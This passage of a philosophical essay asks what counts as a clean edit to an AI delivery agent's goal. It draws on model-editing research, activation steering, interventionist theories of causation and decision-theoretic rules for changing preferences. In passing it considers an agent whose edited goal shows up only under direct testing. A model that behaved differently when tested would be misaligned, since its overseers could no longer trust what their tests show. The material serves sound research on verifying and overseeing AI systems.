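When v is 10, the ring road comes to 5 and the back roads to 6, so the agent takes the back roads. If the makers raise v to 20, the totals become 14 and 12, so the agent pays the toll. It switches when v is about £13.30. The edit changed only v, and the agent's beliefs about the roads and its dislike of losing £4 are the same as before.

The agent's beliefs about what it will do, and what will happen as a result, should change, though. It now expects to take the ring road, so it should raise its estimate of arriving today from 60 to 90 per cent, and give the new figure to a customer who asks. Its beliefs about what would happen on each road if it took that road should stay fixed. A test that compared all the agent's beliefs before and after the edit would wrongly penalise it for the new estimate. Its beliefs may also drift over time, because an agent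 in a hurry looks up the traffic more often and learns different things.

The requirement to leave other ends alone is hard to check. Suppose the makers had kept v at 10 and instead halved the importance of tolls and of everything else the agent cares about. The ring road would come to 9 − 2 = 7 and the back roads to 6. The agent would make all the same choices as when v is doubled, since only the ratios between the numbers affect what it picks. So the makers cannot tell from its choices whether it came to care more about punctuality or less about everything else. If they had weakened only its concern about tolls, they could detect this by making it trade tolls against, say, a customer's convenience.

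Hume's claim is about what would be consistent. An editor may still be unable to change one goal alone, since two logically independent goals may depend on the same weights. Some philosophers also reject the claim. They hold that wanting a thing for its own sake includes thinking it good, so a new final goal brings at least one new belief. A Humean can point to people who want a cigarette and see nothing good in it. But even if the Humean is wrong here, a new goal of punctuality would explain a new belief that punctuality is good, not a new belief that the ring road has no toll.

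### The engineers' standard

Engineers who edit networks made a similar demand for practical reasons. *Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing* (2022) traces the locality requirement to a 2020 proposal for editable training. In the usual test, engineers changed one fact, then checked that the model gave the new answer however the question was phrased and, for locality, that its answers about unrelated matters had stayed the same.

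*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) argued that this test leaves out the other facts that should change with an edit. If an editor changes the team that Lionel Messi plays for, the model should also change its answer about his league and perhaps about the country he lives in. The paper used "ripple effect" for the facts that a model must add, change or delete to fit the edit. The number of these facts varies widely. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum, the language of the city and many other facts, whereas giving the musician Prince another brother would change few.

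Cohen and colleagues tested six things, four that should change after an edit and two that should stay the same. If an edit makes Nicholas Prince's brother, then Prince should become Nicholas's brother, and the professions of Prince's siblings should include Nicholas's. Nicholas should also be a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, and of Prince under his full name. Tyka should still be Prince's sister, and his mother should be the same person as before. They built about 5,000 test edits on this plan and tried three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the target fact but did badly on most of the six tests. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best.

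Under this amendment, a good edit can change more than one thing, but every change must follow from the edit. This agrees with the holist about the league and with the Humean about the mother. Strict isolation has another weakness as a standard. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) notes that an edit that does nothing gets a perfect score for locality, so the score means little unless the edit has also worked.

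The term "ripple effects" has since become confusing. Cohen and colleagues used it for changes that an edit requires, but *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) used it for unwanted side effects. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, credit the term to Cohen and colleagues but define it as unintended changes, such as when an edit to a political fact alters a model's answer about music. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, describe the effect as having both a wanted and an unwanted side, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) scores each side separately. A report of large ripple effects may therefore be good or bad news about an edit, depending on how the paper defines the term.

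Testing only the consequences listed beforehand can miss other changes. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points out that such lists don't reveal which other facts an update has unexpectedly corrupted. The makers of the delivery agent would need to check a broad sample of its behaviour as well as the choices they expect the goal to affect.

Dong and colleagues found two further problems that also apply to goals. If an editor makes Alice and Carol sisters when they have different fathers on record, logic requires a change but doesn't settle whether Alice gets Carol's father or Carol gets Alice's. A goal edit can leave the same kind of choice open, because an agent that wants to save twenty minutes could either change its road or skip a charge. They also found that existing tests could penalise a model for reasoning correctly from a false belief. If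 a model has a university in the wrong city, it will place the university's graduates there too. The researchers rebuilt the tests around each model's own beliefs, and the makers should likewise judge the agent's new routes against what the agent believes.

Their own method works out what follows from an edit and writes those facts into the model as well. It raised the share of logical consequences the model got right from 18.6 to 58.7 per cent when used with one editing technique on a Llama model, and the model's answers about the subject's other properties held up slightly better than before. With fine-tuning on a smaller model, those other answers got worse. A rational-causal holist would find the success less impressive than it sounds, because writing in each consequence separately is much like the makers adjusting the agent's habits one by one.

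It isn't clear how far the standard applies to goals. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) observes that most research on model editing has dealt with facts, because a fact has a clear unit to change and a definite right answer. A goal has neither, and nothing follows from it until we add beliefs. Even for facts, researchers disagree about what should count as unchanged. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), a locality score that compares a model's answers with the truth rose from 38.6 before editing to 46.5 after a loosely constrained edit, even though the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's only 17 per cent of the time. The makers of the delivery agent can't compare its answers with the truth, because there is no list of true answers about what it should want, so they have to compare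 it with the original version.

### Goals that guide only some choices

So far the problem has been changes in behaviour that shouldn't occur. Holists worry more about expected changes that don't occur, and the most useful reply to this worry comes from philosophers who think that minds are fragmented.

Andy Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021) retells an example from David Lewis. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but they needn't have made his behaviour incoherent. In Egan's elaboration, Lewis uses one consistent map on the street and a different one on the train. Egan borrows Seth Yalcin's image of a person's beliefs as an atlas, with different pages guiding different behaviour.

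A person can even act on separate sets of beliefs at the same time. Egan adapts a case from Robert Stalnaker in which Ron plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their games. We need to attribute sound beliefs about strategy to Ron to explain his moves, and bad ones to explain his advice.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, represent this idea with an access table, which lists situations in which an agent might have to choose and, beside each, the information the agent can immediately use there. When asked where Beatrice Ogden lives, Jack can say at once that she lives in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he struggles to answer. A table with a row for each question predicts both reactions, which we couldn't do just by saying that he does or doesn't believe she lives there.

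These tables list information. Whether goals fragment in the same way is a less explored question, and *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021) asks whether tables of values would work and how we should judge them rationally. If they do work, the delivery agent might look like this after its edit:

| Choice the agent faces | Weight on arriving today |
|---|---|
| Which road to take | Higher than before |
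| Whether to stop and recharge | Same as before |

A strict holist would take the second row as evidence that the goal isn't real. A fragmentationist would say that the agent has the goal but doesn't apply it to charging. People often do this. One of Egan's friends lost power to his television in a thunderstorm and went upstairs to check his e-mail on a computer that ran off the same supply. He knew that computers need electricity. He felt foolish when the screen stayed dark, and he would have had no reason to feel that way if he hadn't known.

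The friend's embarrassment suggests a way to tell a fragmented goal from a missing one. When the agent pulls in to recharge, the makers could ask whether the stop will make it late. If it has the goal and merely failed to apply it, the question should be enough to make it reconsider. But the question might also act as a hint to hurry, so the makers would have to ask an unedited copy too. If both copies drive on without charging, the makers have learned nothing about the edit. If the agent admits that the stop will make it late, has no competing reason to stop and charges anyway, it may be following a habit, as animals sometimes do.

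Egan argues that fragmentation isn't always irrational. Someone whose beliefs come partly from an unreliable source may do better if the bad ones stay separate from the rest and can't spread by inference. So a new goal that affects only some of an agent's behaviour doesn't necessarily show that the agent reasons badly.

The danger of fragmentation is that if we can draw the rows as finely as we like, any behaviour will fit some table. An agent that says "tonight" in the direct test and otherwise behaves as before would have a goal of arriving tonight that operates only during direct tests. Elga and Rayo see this problem, and want the situations in a table to be fine enough to capture as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. "Choosing a road" meets this standard because it covers thousands of trips that the makers never tried,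 but "answering the makers' test question" does not, because it is little more than a redescription of one response. The makers can limit the freedom to invent fragments in the same way as the freedom to invent convenient beliefs, by writing down the rows before they edit.

### What remains in dispute

Holists should accept that a goal can change while the agent's other final goals and most of its beliefs stay the same, and that the agent may fail to apply the new goal in some situations. Their opponents should accept that means must change with ends, and that a change confined to a single test question is not a change of goal. The two sides would then agree about most ordinary cases. For example, both would welcome the switch to the ring road but not the arithmetic mistakes.

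The two sides still disagree about an agent that applies its new goal to roads but never to charging, even after a reminder. Fragmentationists can treat this as a real goal with a limited range, if the range is systematic enough. On the constitutive version of holism, the agent has the goal only to a degree, and there is nothing further to discover about whether it has the goal. The makers need to settle this before they test the agent, because it determines whether they should keep looking for a fault in the edit.

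The disagreement is different when the goal does not explain a change in behaviour. If the agent drives exactly as a punctual agent should but also writes curtly for no reason connected with time, defenders of the strong reading of modularity have some evidence that no separate goal exists. Frances Egan would say that the goal may be separate in what it does even if its parts also serve other purposes. An interpretationist might say that the agent has become both punctual and curt, and see no further question about which weights produced each change.

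The hardest disagreement is over whether caring more about punctuality differs from caring proportionately less about everything else, since both lead the agent to make the same choices. A Humean who thinks of each goal as an inner state can insist that only one description of the edit is true and look inside the network to find out which. An interpretationist, who has only the pattern of choices to go on, takes both to describe the same edit.

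## The causal view: the route of an effect matters, not the number of effects

Some philosophers define a cause by what would happen if an experiment changed it. They ask whether an edit produced each change in behaviour by changing the goal or in some other way, so they can ignore how much behaviour changes. Holists, by contrast, distrust an edit that changes too little, and their opponents distrust one that changes too much.

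### Woodward's conditions

The philosopher James Woodward always defines a clean intervention, I, for a pair of variables: X, which the experimenter changes, and Y, the outcome she watches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions for such an intervention. For the delivery agent, I is the edit, X is how much the agent cares about arriving today, and Y could be its choice of road.

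1. The edit alone determines how much the agent cares about arriving today. Whatever used to influence that concern stops influencing it.
2. The edit does not act on the choice of road directly, for instance by making the words "ring road" a likelier answer to any question.
3. Nothing that causes the edit also affects the choice of road by another route. The makers would break this condition if they switched the edit on only in heavy traffic, because traffic changes the agent's route anyway.
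4. The edit leaves the other causes of the choice as they were. An edit that also made the agent mind tolls less would break this condition.

In a diagram, a clean edit is a single chain of arrows:

edit → concern for arriving today → choice of road

A fat-handed edit adds a path that misses out the goal:

edit → dislike of tolls → choice of road

Woodward makes two exceptions, which Baetu quotes in full in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*. An intervention may change anything between X and Y, such as the agent's plan for the evening. It may also change anything between I and X, as long as this affects Y only through X. An edit can therefore alter many weights and still be clean, as long as those changes affect the agent's driving only through the goal.

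Suppose an edit leads to a hundred changes in a month: fifty trips on the ring road, thirty skipped charges and twenty refused detours. If they all happened because the agent cares more about arriving today, the edit is clean with respect to every one. Another edit might change only which roads the agent takes and how long its messages are. If it shortens the messages directly rather than through the goal, it is fat-handed with respect to them, even though it has far fewer effects.

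It may still be clean with respect to the roads, provided message length affects where the van goes no more than a blue tongue affects sleep. The makers would be mistaken only if they counted short messages as an effect of the goal.

The number of changes is not, by itself, evidence for or against a change of goal. The many side effects that Ong and colleagues counted could have come from a single internal change with many consequences, or from a vector that acted directly on many things at once. A count is informative only if someone has worked out beforehand how many choices the goal should affect.

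The size of one effect can mislead in the same way. Say the agent skips six more charges a month after the edit, which raised its concern for arriving today by two units. Each unit might account for three skipped charges. Or each might account for only one, while the edit caused the other four by weakening the agent's habit of stopping:

all through the goal: 2 × 3 + 0 = 6
partly around it: 2 × 1 + 4 = 6

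The driving logs would look the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to apply the edit while holding the agent's concern at its old level, as experiments that block a route try to do. The agent would then skip no extra charges in the first case and four in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general point with two sets of equations that imply all the same correlations but different outcomes if an experimenter set the middle variable.

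### Campbell's objection to mental surgery

The rational-causal version of holism does not rule out a clean edit to a goal, even though changing the goal changes much else. The beliefs and plans that change as a result lie between the goal and the behaviour, where Woodward allows changes. The difficulty is with what comes before the goal in the causal order.

An agent's concern for arriving today normally depends on its reasons. If the customer writes that tomorrow would suit her, the concern should weaken. But under Woodward's conditions the edit alone determines the concern, so her message can't change it. In *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, Campbell set out to extend Woodward's account to the mind and explain how reasons can be causes. He came to think that this demand for "surgical" interventions prevents that, and concluded that the account needs amending before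 anyone applies it to psychology. *Interventionism and mental surgery* (Kaiserman 2018) presents the objection as a consequence of the surgical constraint, because an experimenter who intervenes on a psychological state has to suspend the rational agency she wanted to study.

How much this matters depends on whether the goal is final or instrumental. If Hume is right, no change in belief could lead an agent to give up a final goal, so a surgical edit has few links between belief and goal to remove. The damage is clear when the goal is instrumental. Suppose the agent wanted to arrive today only to please the customer. After a surgical edit, it would still want to arrive today even if she asked it not to come. Its makers meant to strengthen an instrumental goal but produced something that works like a final one.

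Campbell can be partly answered even if we keep the surgical condition. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version of interventionism, an intervention takes one variable out of the control of its usual mechanism and leaves every other mechanism undisturbed. Surgery on the goal therefore cuts the causal arrows into it but keeps the arrows out of it. An agent with a goal fixed this way can still compare roads, notice that a bridge has closed and change its plan, but it can no longer reconsider the goal. That loss is serious if the makers want to know how the agent forms goals, and smaller if they want to know what the goal does.

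The more thorough remedy drops the requirement that the edit alone determine the goal and keeps the other three conditions. The edit then adds to the agent's concern, which the agent's reasons continue to influence. Baetu mentions Eberhardt and Scheines's formal treatment of such "soft" interventions and points out that biologists use them all the time. For example, researchers who make a cell overexpress a gene do not fix the amount of the gene's product, but they still show that the gene matters by comparing the cell with others like it.

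Ordinary steering is also soft. Suppose one number in the agent's activations is 3 when a customer is waiting and 1 when she says that tomorrow will do. A vector that adds 4 produces 7 and 5, so her message still makes a difference. The alternative is to replace the activation with a chosen target and then run the rest of the network. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) treats this as the basic operation. If the target is 7, the number is 7 whatever she writes. Campbell's complaint therefore applies more to replacement than to steering, although strong steering can have the same effect. If the later layers respond identically to anything above 4, the agent no longer reacts to her message.

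Campbell has since looked for another way to know about mental causes. According to a review, *Causation in Psychology by John Campbell*, he argues in his 2020 book that we can use imagination to follow causal processes in other people, such as the one that led from Sally's humiliation to her depression. He also argues that these processes are unique to humans. If so, the makers of the delivery agent can't use this method and have to go back to experiments.

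A goal could still be a cause even if every available edit to it were fat-handed. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but perhaps nobody could ever change it surgically, because any mass large enough to shift the moon would also pull on the sea. Woodward thinks the causal claim still holds, because we can use Newtonian theory to work out what would happen if the moon alone moved. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, defends a similar standard for the mind. On this view, psychology explains an action by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had altered the agent's psychological states. Nobody has a comparable theory of delivery agents, so when the edits are fat-handed, the makers have much less basis for working out what changing the goal alone would do.

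### Eronen on what psychological interventions change

Psychologists have long had this problem. For example, they would like to know whether negative thoughts cause anxiety or merely accompany it. A therapist can try to make a patient's thoughts less negative, but she will probably also give him hope and company. Eronen (2020) argues in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* that psychological interventions are typically "fat-handed", meaning they change several variables at once, and "soft", meaning they don't completely determine any of them. He says it is unknown how much anyone can learn about causes from such interventions.

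His second complaint is that mental states are hard to measure, so psychologists can't reliably find out how fat-handed a particular intervention was. In studies of climate change, for example, researchers have tried to alter how distant the problem feels to people to see whether this alters their concern. *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (2022), which cites Eronen, found that checks on whether the manipulation had worked often failed, and that they did not all measure the same level of distance.

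In an earlier version of the paper, Eronen (2018) also argued that holding other causes fixed is realistic only for groups of people, by comparing averages, and that a result about a group does not justify conclusions about any one member.

This last problem nearly disappears for neural networks. Baetu describes the work biologists do to make two systems comparable by breeding genetically identical strains, keeping them in standard conditions and synchronising cells so that they divide at the same time. The makers of the delivery agent can just copy it. They can give the edited and unedited copies the same parcels, maps and messages, and fix any random choices in the software, so that the two start out identical except for the edit. If the edit is a steering vector, they can also give another copy a random vector of the same length as a placebo, much as biologists who infect cells by shaking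 in a virus also shake the control cells.

A perfect control does not fix a fat-handed intervention, though. Baetu explicitly distinguishes comparable systems from an accurate intervention. If the systems are comparable but the intervention hits several targets, the researcher has shown that the intervention made a difference, but not which target was responsible. If the edited copy skips a charge and the unedited copy doesn't, the edit caused the skipped charge, but we still don't know whether it did so through the goal.

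Eronen's measurement problem also remains, in a different form. A psychologist can't read a patient's thoughts, whereas the makers can read every activation in the network exactly, before and after the edit. But they wanted to measure how much the agent cares about arriving today, and the activations aren't labelled with what they represent. Someone has to propose which pattern of activations corresponds to the goal and provide evidence for that proposal.

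Researchers can gather some evidence without steering by using an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, record an activation, and put it in place of the corresponding activation while the network processes a different input. The makers could record the agent's state when a customer urgently needs a parcel and insert it while the agent handles a routine order. *Causal Abstraction* argues that steering without such swaps may reveal how to control a network's reasoning but will not uncover how it reasons. This is because a swap uses a state the network actually enters, so its effects are evidence about how the network normally works.

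*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes this comparison in an experiment. The researchers start from a shuffled prompt, use the model's activations on the correct prompt as the standard, and compare three interventions: adding a steering vector at its usual strength, adding it at the size of the natural difference between the two prompts, and patching in the model's own activation. If a vector works only when it is much larger than any natural difference, its success is weak evidence of what the model ordinarily does. This would apply to a vector that made the delivery agent hurry only at ten times the strength of a real customer's plea.

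The direction of an edit to a network's activations matters as well as its size. The usual method moves activations in a straight line, which can take them off the curved surface where they ordinarily lie. *Manifold Steering* describes a method that moves them along this surface, which makes the edit more like a change the network could undergo naturally. The edit may still change several things together, because a natural state may combine them. For example, an agent with an urgent customer may want to arrive soon, expect a complaint and write curtly, all at once.

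### When a change is part of the goal

So far this section has treated a goal and its effects as separate. On the constitutive version of holism, some of these supposed effects are part of the goal itself. If caring about arriving today consists partly in being ready to take faster roads, the edit creates the concern and the readiness together, and the concern does not cause the readiness. Similarly, when a choir gets louder because its singers do, we wouldn't say that the choir's loudness causes the singers' loudness. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) explains such cases as fat-handed interventions, in which the experimenter changes the whole and the part together, and holds that neither causes the other.

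This problem for Woodward's account extends beyond the parts of a pattern to mental states. Most philosophers of mind think that mental states supervene on physical ones, meaning that a mental state can't change unless something physical changes too. If an agent's goal supervenes on its activations, nobody can change the goal while holding all the activations fixed. But Woodward's original definition of a cause required holding fixed every other variable that isn't on the path to the effect. Michael Baumgartner concluded that, by this definition, mental states cause nothing. Kistler (2025) notes that the conditions on interventions similarly make it impossible to manipulate a mechanism and its constituents in the way that a well-known test of constitution requires.

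Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, responded that his critics were holding the wrong things fixed. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, says that an intervention on a higher-level variable changes its lower-level realiser at the same time, and that the realiser is not a rival explanation of what follows. His example is total cholesterol, which is the sum of a harmful and a protective component. If a doctor had to hold the total and the protective component fixed, she could never change the harmful one, and would have to conclude that it has no effect on the heart. Woodward says we shouldn't require her to change the harmful component while the other two stay fixed, because that is arithmetically impossible.

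For the delivery agent, the exemption means that an edit isn't fat-handed merely because it changes the activations that realise the goal. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, by Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel, gives a more exact account of what such an edit must leave alone. It defines a "horizontally surgical" intervention as, roughly, one that is surgical at each level taken separately. Such an edit could change the agent's concern for arriving today together with the activations that realise it, but not the agent's dislike of tolls.

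Baetu thinks the exemption is a mistake. If an experiment changes a mental state and its physical basis together, either could explain the result, and exempting one of them doesn't supply the missing evidence. He also objects that the cholesterol example contains an unstated empirical claim. If "total cholesterol" is only a name for a sum, we could have chosen another formula, and we learn nothing about the body from the definition. If it means that all the cholesterol in the blood comes in these two forms, that is a hypothesis about the body, and tests might refute it. So someone who exempts a variable needs evidence that its relation to the other one isn't causal.

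He contrasts this with the caution of some pain researchers. Rainville and colleagues used hypnotic suggestion to change how unpleasant people found a painful heat without changing how intense it felt. Activity changed in the anterior cingulate cortex but not in the somatosensory cortex. This was remarkably precise for a psychological intervention, but the researchers reported a correlation and did not say that the unpleasantness caused the brain activity, because nobody knew exactly what the suggestion had acted on or what physical state the ratings measured.

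Baetu's objection is a good one against careless use of the exemption. Makers who wanted to defend their edit could say that short messages are part of being punctual, and so excuse a side effect of curt training texts. But his objection seems too strong as a general rule. Every edit to a network changes numbers, and if that disqualified every claim about what the numbers realise, no experiment could show that a goal did anything. A reasonable compromise is to exempt a change only if the makers said beforehand, for reasons that don't depend on the result, that it belongs to the goal.

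### Whether an interpreted state can be a cause

Interpretationists face an older doubt about how a desire can cause behaviour if it is only something we ascribe because it makes that behaviour predictable. Eronen, in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, answers that Woodward's account of causation requires only that there is a coherent way of changing the cause and that the effect changes as a result. A newspaper's editorial policy, for example, can change how people vote even though it has no single physical location.

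Beliefs and desires meet the same standard. Jane hears Jim say that he is going for coffee and predicts that he will walk to the kitchen. She can also predict that he would have gone to the cafeteria if he had thought the kitchen pot was empty. Experiments on memory confirm that intervening on such a state can change behaviour. Subjects watch a video of a pickpocket in a black hat, and an experimenter later tells them that the hat was red. When asked what they saw, they tend to report a red hat because the experimenter has changed their belief.

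Baumgartner replies that the exemption seems to make a mental state a cause of everything its physical basis causes, simply by stipulation. Suppose a mental state supervenes on a physical state that causes some behaviour. Any change to the mental state brings a change in the physical state, which may change the behaviour, and under the exemption this counts as an effect of the mental state. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) still rank the general argument that physical causes exclude mental ones among the most prominent objections to mental causation.

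Eronen's answer is that real mental states have many possible physical bases, and this lets the two come apart. Imagine that the makers have three vectors, each of which makes the agent care more about arriving today by way of different activations. With all three, the agent takes the ring road. With only one of them does it write shorter messages. The choice of road goes with the goal, however the network happens to realise it, whereas the short messages go with one particular realisation. An interpretationist can therefore say that the goal changed the road and did not shorten the messages, without claiming that the goal is a separate item inside the network. (If the makers built all three vectors from the same texts about curt drivers, the messages would shorten every time, and this comparison would mislead them.)

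Eronen concedes that once we know the whole causal structure at every level, no further experiment could decide whether the mental state is "really" a cause. But experiments can decide whether a stable pattern exists at the level of goals, and in some systems it may not. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* makes a similar point about total cholesterol, which it judges unsuitable as a cause in a study of heart disease. If strengthening "concern for arriving today" makes the agent pay tolls under one vector and avoid them under another, with its beliefs and other goals unchanged, then the makers have probably given a single name to a mixture, and they should look for a better variable.

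### Sorting changes by their route

A collateral change can be downstream of the goal, part of having the goal, or the result of a route that bypasses it. A downstream change happens because the goal changed. A change that is part of having the goal helps to make it true that the agent has the goal, so there is no causal step between them. A bypassing change comes from the edit without depending on the goal. The same observed behaviour can fall under different headings, depending on how it came about:

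| What the makers see | Downstream of the goal | Part of having the goal | Bypassing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trips on the ring road | The agent compares arrival times and picks the faster road | A readiness to pick faster roads is some of what the concern consists in | The edit makes "ring road" a likelier answer whatever the question |
| Fewer charging stops | The agent drops a stop to save time | A readiness to give up avoidable stops is some of what the concern consists in | The edit weakens the habit of stopping |
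| Shorter messages | The van waits while the agent writes, so the agent writes less | Unlikely, since a punctual agent can be chatty | The texts behind the vector came from curt drivers |
| More miscounted parcels | The agent rushes its sums | Unlikely, since counting badly is no part of wanting to be on time | The edit disturbs activations that arithmetic also uses |

Only a constitutive holist needs the middle column, and she should list standing dispositions there instead of single trips, because one drive along the ring road expresses the agent's concern but isn't part of it. A rational-causal holist would move the middle column's entries to the downstream column. Both can divide the changes among columns, since the goal may produce some of the six skipped charges while causes that bypass it produce the rest.

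The route of a change in behaviour also doesn't settle whether the change is coherent. An edit that weakens an agent's habit of stopping may happen to save time, so the agent behaves as a punctual agent should, but for a reason unrelated to punctuality. Conversely, a courier may be so anxious to be on time that she drops her keys down a drain. Her desire to be on time caused the accident but gave her no reason to drop the keys. Similarly, an agent's hurry may cause it to miscount parcels without giving it a reason to miscount them.

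## How far a change of goal should spread

The makers of an edited agent need to know what a rational agent with the new goal would do differently. Otherwise they can't tell which changes in behaviour the goal gives the edited agent a reason to make. Decision theory has a formula for this, which calculates a new value for each of the agent's options from its old values, its beliefs and the change in what it wants.

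### A rule for changed values

In the formula, the probability p(X) is how strongly the agent believes X, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the desirability v(X) is how much the agent would welcome learning that X is true. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley, 2007) takes both measures from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a prospect is an average over the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each way is.

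In one of Bradley's examples, a man is thinking about an invitation to lunch. His friend will serve either take-away pizza, which he rather likes, or home-made lasagne, which he can barely stomach. If pizza is worth 4 to him and lasagne −4, and he thinks them equally likely, the invitation is worth 0. Then his wife reminds him that they had lasagne last time. This makes him certain of pizza, so the invitation is now worth 4 to him, even though his tastes have not changed.

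Suppose instead that he learns nothing but comes to like lasagne, which rises from −4 to 2. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, calls such a change pure, because no change of belief drives it, and states Bradley's rule for it:

v\*(X) = v(X) + Σᵢ [v\*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p(Aᵢ given X)

The stars mark values after the change. The Aᵢ form a partition, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Here they are a pizza lunch, a lasagne lunch and no lunch. The rule multiplies the change in each possibility's value by that possibility's probability if X is true, and Σ adds up the results. The value of a lasagne lunch rose by 6, and its probability is one half if the man gets his invitation, so the value of the invitation rises by 3.

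### The delivery agent's sums

For the delivery agent, the partition has two members, arriving today and not arriving today. Suppose that the edit raises the value of arriving today from 2 to 10 and leaves the value of not arriving at 0. The fast road gives a 0.9 chance of arriving today and costs 3, while the slow road gives a 0.5 chance and costs 1. Before the edit, the two roads are worth

fast road: 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2
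slow road: 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0

so the agent takes the slow road. Arriving today has gained 8, so the fast road gains 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and the slow road gains 0.5 × 8 = 4. The fast road is now worth 6 and the slow road 4, and the agent switches.

The table adds two variations. In one, the agent believes something is blocking the fast road, which cuts the chance of arriving today to 0.3. In the other, the agent is on the slow road and can play the radio, which is worth 0.1 to it and doesn't affect when it arrives.

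| Option | Chance of arriving today | Value before | Gain | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast road | 0.9 | −1.2 | 7.2 | 6 |
| Slow road | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Fast road, believed blocked | 0.3 | −2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Slow road, radio on | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Slow road, radio off | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

An agent that believes the fast road is blocked stays on the slow road, although its goal has changed as much as the other agent's. With the values in this example, it should switch only if it puts the chance of arriving by the fast road above 0.7. If the makers don't check what it believes about the road, they might wrongly conclude that the edit failed.

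The radio example shows why the makers should compare options instead of looking at one value at a time. Playing the radio and leaving it off both gain 4, a large change that gives the agent no new reason to touch the switch. The gain also depends on the scale we use. In Bradley's full theory, something already certain keeps the same desirability throughout, because learning it would be no news, so we have to subtract the same amount from every option. If the agent puts its overall chance of arriving today at 0.5, that amount is 4, which leaves the fast road at 2, the slow road at 0 and both radio options at their original values. The agent's choices are the same on either scale.

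The new goal should therefore change only those choices where the options differ in their chance of getting the parcel there today, and differ by enough to reverse the agent's ranking. Arriving today depends on roads, charging stops and the order of deliveries, so the agent could rationally change many of its choices. If the makers had instead made the agent dislike music, it would be just as rational for it to turn the radio off and drive as before. Holists are right to expect wide effects from many goals, but those effects are wide because the goals bear on many of the agent's choices, not because they are real goals.

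However, Bradley describes desirability as the value of a piece of news, which can differ from the value of making the news true. Suppose the agent texts customers "nearly there" only when the van is close. Learning that it was about to send this text would be very good news for an agent that wants to arrive today, so the rule raises the text's value sharply. But sending the text early would not bring the parcel closer. To predict choices, the makers should use the chance that an option would lead to arriving today, and ignore any extra chance that arises only because the option is a sign of arriving today.

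### Preferences that should stay the same

Bradley's rule holds only if the agent's conditional preferences are rigid. A conditional preference is a preference between two things on the supposition that something else is true, and it is rigid if the change of goal doesn't alter it. In Bradley's example, a woman decides to get fit and becomes keener on a long walk to work. But supposing she takes the walk, she may be as keen as before to telephone her mother.

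Supposing that both roads would get the delivery agent there today, it prefers the slow road, which costs 2 less. It prefers the slow road by the same amount supposing that both would make it late. The edit shouldn't alter either preference, because the agent's only new reason to take the fast road is that this makes arriving today more likely. If it now prefers the fast road even supposing that both would get it there today, the edit may have given it a liking for that road.

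The makers would need to measure the strength of these preferences as well as their direction. An edit that also halved the agent's dislike of spending money would shrink the slow road's advantage from 2 to 1. The agent would still prefer the slow road in both suppositions, so a test that recorded only which road it chose would miss the extra change.

Rigidity can fail even when people learn something true. Bradley mentions learning about the effects of heavy drinking by drinking heavily, and finding out about a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. Both experiences will probably change a person in ways that don't follow from what she has learned. He concludes that if the apparent counterexamples to rigidity are real, his theorem describes when his rule applies and doesn't show that everyone ought to follow it. A goal edit is more like drinking heavily than like reading about the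 effects, so the makers can't assume that rigidity holds.

### Changing as little as possible

The calculations so far have assumed that the makers know the value of arriving today rose from 2 to 10. But they observed only one reversed choice in the direct test. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson built a model that starts from this kind of information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), he adapted it from a theory of how people should revise their beliefs. The model covers four changes: gaining a preference, losing one, adding an option, and removing one. When an agent gains a preference, the revised set of preferences must be consistent, include the new one, and otherwise be as similar as possible to the old set.

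Grüne-Yanoff compares the two models with a choice of restaurants. A woman prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying both menus, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. She can't simply add this to her other preferences, because they would then run in a circle. Three orders, from best to worst, would accommodate it:

- Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan
- Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi
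- Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan

Hansson's model counts the pairs that have switched places. The last order reverses all three pairs and the others reverse only two, so the model rules it out and leaves a tie between the others. We could break the tie if we knew which restaurant had moved in the woman's ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this for someone who grows tired of a favourite mustard. If only the Chinese restaurant moved, the woman should now rank it first and keep Afghan above Bangladeshi.

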